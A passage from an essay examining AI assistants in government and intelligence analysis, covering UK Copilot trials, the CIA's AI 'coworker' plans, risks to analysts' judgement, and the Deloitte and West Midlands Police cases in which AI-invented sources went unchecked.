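In all three British trials, officials used Copilot for their own jobs. The Department for Business and Trade chose analysis, finance and delivery staff for the spreadsheet task so that inexperience would not affect the results. That was sensible for the department's purposes, but it excluded the inexperienced staff a test of expertise would need. Nobody compared a government lawyer's work on a legal question with that of a policy official using Copilot, or tested what users could do after losing access to Copilot.

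The interviews at the Department for Work and Pensions suggest that users trusted Copilot most when it summarised material they already knew, because they could tell whether the summary was right. They were more careful with web sources and unfamiliar topics. Someone who had attended a meeting was better placed to correct the notes than someone who used them to avoid attending.

At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of diary-keepers said Copilot had given them false or misleading information as fact, and 43% said it hadn't. The 43% includes both people who got no false information and people who got some and believed it. An easy way to tell them apart would be to plant a few errors in a set of summaries and see who finds them.

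Office assistants have improved a great deal since 2024, particularly with spreadsheets, so the poor Excel results are probably out of date. But the weakness in the method remains. If a department repeated the 2024 survey with a late-2026 agent, users would probably report much larger savings, and the department would still not know whether the work was right.

### What an intelligence analyst is for

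Errors are even harder to find in intelligence analysis. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as something decision-makers delegate. A minister can't sit in on another government's cabinet meeting or inspect its missiles, so an intelligence service collects information for her, and its analysts work out what it means. They compare reports from agents, satellites and intercepted messages, consider competing explanations, and tell the minister what is probably happening and how sure they are.

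Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for American intelligence analysts. They have to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgements. They also have to express probability consistently. For example, "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%.

Some of these standards are easy to check from the text alone. A program could flag a paragraph that calls the same event "likely" and "almost certain". Judging whether the analyst considered the right alternatives is much harder. Suppose a country moves 30,000 troops to its border, and an analyst considers whether this is an invasion, an exercise or a bluff. Her paper appears to meet the standard. But if the government moved the troops because it feared a mutiny in the capital, probably only someone who knew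 that country's army would notice that her paper had missed this explanation.

Analysts also get poor feedback. If a predicted invasion doesn't happen, the analyst may have been wrong, or her warning may have led someone to prevent it. AI systems can now forecast world events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, but in the tournaments that established this, they answered questions that someone else had written.

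### The CIA's AI co-workers

Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, who described the plans in a speech on 9 April 2026, expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

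Accounts of that first report differ on human involvement. Defense One reports Ellis as saying only that the agency used AI to generate it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, as its title suggests. If an analyst commissioned, checked and corrected the report, AI assisted with the work rather than doing it alone. An intelligence report can also be anything from a digest of foreign broadcasts to a judgement about a leader's intentions. Without a comparison with an analyst's work on the same material, the report shows that the CIA was willing to use AI this way, but it shows little about how well AI did the job.

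Ellis promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but would help draft key judgements, edit text and check drafts against the agency's standards. Editing and checking are fairly consistent with that promise, but drafting key judgements is less so, because these are an assessment's main conclusions and deciding which comes first is a good deal of the thinking. An analyst can still reject the draft, but she may find it hard to ignore, like the consultants who had GPT-4's answer in front of them.

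The CIA is also in a hurry. In a speech that June, its director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, since no approach was free of risk (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). He added that good intelligence would always need good judgement and that only people could decide which path to follow. But the agency can correct course only after it discovers its mistakes, which can take years in intelligence analysis.

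### Who frames the question

One argument for caution is that AI can influence an analyst before she has reached any conclusion. If she asks it for possible explanations of a troop movement, it may suggest an invasion, an exercise or a bluff, and list the evidence for and against each. She may then analyze those three very well but never consider a mutiny. A fact-checker would not catch the omission, because nothing in her paper is false.

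Using AI can also make an analyst's work harder to review. Before AI, a reviewer could ask why she had dismissed an explanation and learn something about her reasoning from the answer. If the AI produced the list of explanations, she may never have considered that one, and the finished paper doesn't show which parts were hers. Requiring her to record her prompts and mark the AI's contributions would help the reviewer, though he would have more to read.

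Junior analysts could also learn less. They learn partly from the awkward questions a mentor asks about a draft, such as how they know that a talkative general speaks for the rest of the army. An AI editor may hide that weak point before the mentor sees the draft. The Dutch professional who got only "two notes" back on his AI-polished work described something similar.

AI could also make analysts agree too easily. If five analysts work independently and each has a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of an AI system that is right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80%, even though each analyst is now more accurate, because they all make the same mistakes. The loss would be smaller for real analysts, who already share some mistakes because they read many of the same reports.

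Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues more broadly in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital systems that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain. He thinks the damage rarely appears as an immediate error.

This reasoning is plausible, and the experiments on consultants and doctors lend it some support, but there are few public trials of AI with working analysts to test it. A useful trial would give two groups of analysts the same file on the troop movement and give only one group an AI-written list of explanations. The researchers would leave the true explanation off the list and count how many people in each group found it.

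### The cost of not using it

Two think tanks, the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued in 2024 that the bigger danger is analysts who distrust AI and don't use it. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, goes further in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, where he warns that without radical change the American intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realize it.

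The best reason for using AI is that agencies collect far more than people can read. If an analyst receives 1,000 reports a week, five of which contain signs of an attack, and has time to read only 100 chosen at random, she will find one of the five every two weeks on average. An AI system that flags 50 reports, including four of the five, would be a great help, even though 46 of the flags would be false alarms. She can read all 50 and judge them for herself, but she won't see what the system missed, so someone should regularly read a sample of the rejected reports.

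This use of AI gives analysts better material but still relies on their expertise. Some proposals are more ambitious. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collecting, analysing and distributing information with teams of people and machines that do all three at once. That would be faster, but it could also remove some of the pauses that give colleagues time to object.

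AI might also make analysis easier to review. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that a finished paper usually leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases she weighed in her sources. With well-designed AI tools, she could record each step so that others could search and audit her reasoning. Such a record is a good answer to the complaint that reviewers can't see what the AI contributed, but only a partial answer to the worry about framing, because it would omit any explanation the analyst hadn't considered.

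### A little knowledge of AI

The two camps disagree partly about whether analysts trust AI too much or too little. A 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn suggests that how much people trust AI depends on how much they know about it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. Participants could get advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how thoroughly they said the AI had been tested.

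People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and with how competent the adviser was said to be.

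If the pattern holds for analysts, a short introductory course could turn people who ignore AI into people who believe it too readily. But the researchers didn't randomly assign knowledge of AI, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, and their task of identifying an aircraft takes seconds and has a right answer. An analyst may spend weeks on a question with no right answer, working with colleagues whose job is to challenge her conclusions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how ordinary people respond to a military warning than about how the CIA will use its AI co-workers.

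### Deloitte's missing books

Two public failures show what can happen when nobody checks the work. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed a computer system that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid about A$440,000 for the review and published it that summer.

Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague and on a subject outside her field. The book didn't exist. Other references and a quotation from a court judgment were also made up. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

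The consultants who wrote the report, whoever approved it at Deloitte, or the officials who received it could have caught this earlier by looking up the sources. The original report listed 141 references. At five minutes each, one person could have searched for all of them in about 12 hours, a trivial expense on a contract of that size. Rudge's expertise let him spot the problem at a glance, but an intern with no legal training could have found it by searching a library catalogue.

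GPT-4o almost certainly invented the references, but weak review was the main cause of the failure. Language models were well known by 2025 to make up sources, and the department was paying Deloitte for assurance, which is largely checking.

The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. But either the invented sources supported the conclusions, in which case removing them should have weakened the conclusions, or they served only to make the report look better researched than it was. Rudge doubted that anyone could trust the recommendations, given how Deloitte had produced the report. They may still be sound, but catalogue searches couldn't establish that. Checking them would take someone who understood both the benefits system and the software.

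### A match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match at Aston Villa the following month. The group relied on an assessment by West Midlands Police, which mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he wrote to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee to correct this, having learned that the false result came from Microsoft Copilot. The civil service had been testing products from the same family a year earlier.

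The officer who used Copilot, a supervisor, or any member of the advisory group could have caught the error in about a minute by checking West Ham's past fixtures. Football fans might have been suspicious without checking. The mistake came to light only after the ban, when politicians and journalists examined the police's evidence. By then the force's leaders had also given Parliament a wrong account of the mistake's source, so they evidently didn't know how their staff were using AI.

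The assessment had other problems besides the false match. Dutch police disputed its description of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the case and found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured, and had overstated the threat from Maccabi's supporters. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

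AI therefore played a smaller part here than in the Deloitte case. Copilot supplied a false claim to people who were inclined to believe it, and they would probably have recommended the ban anyway. A more accurate assistant would have left out the West Ham match, but it might also have helped the officers build a more convincing case for the decision they had already made, unless one of them had asked it for evidence against the ban.
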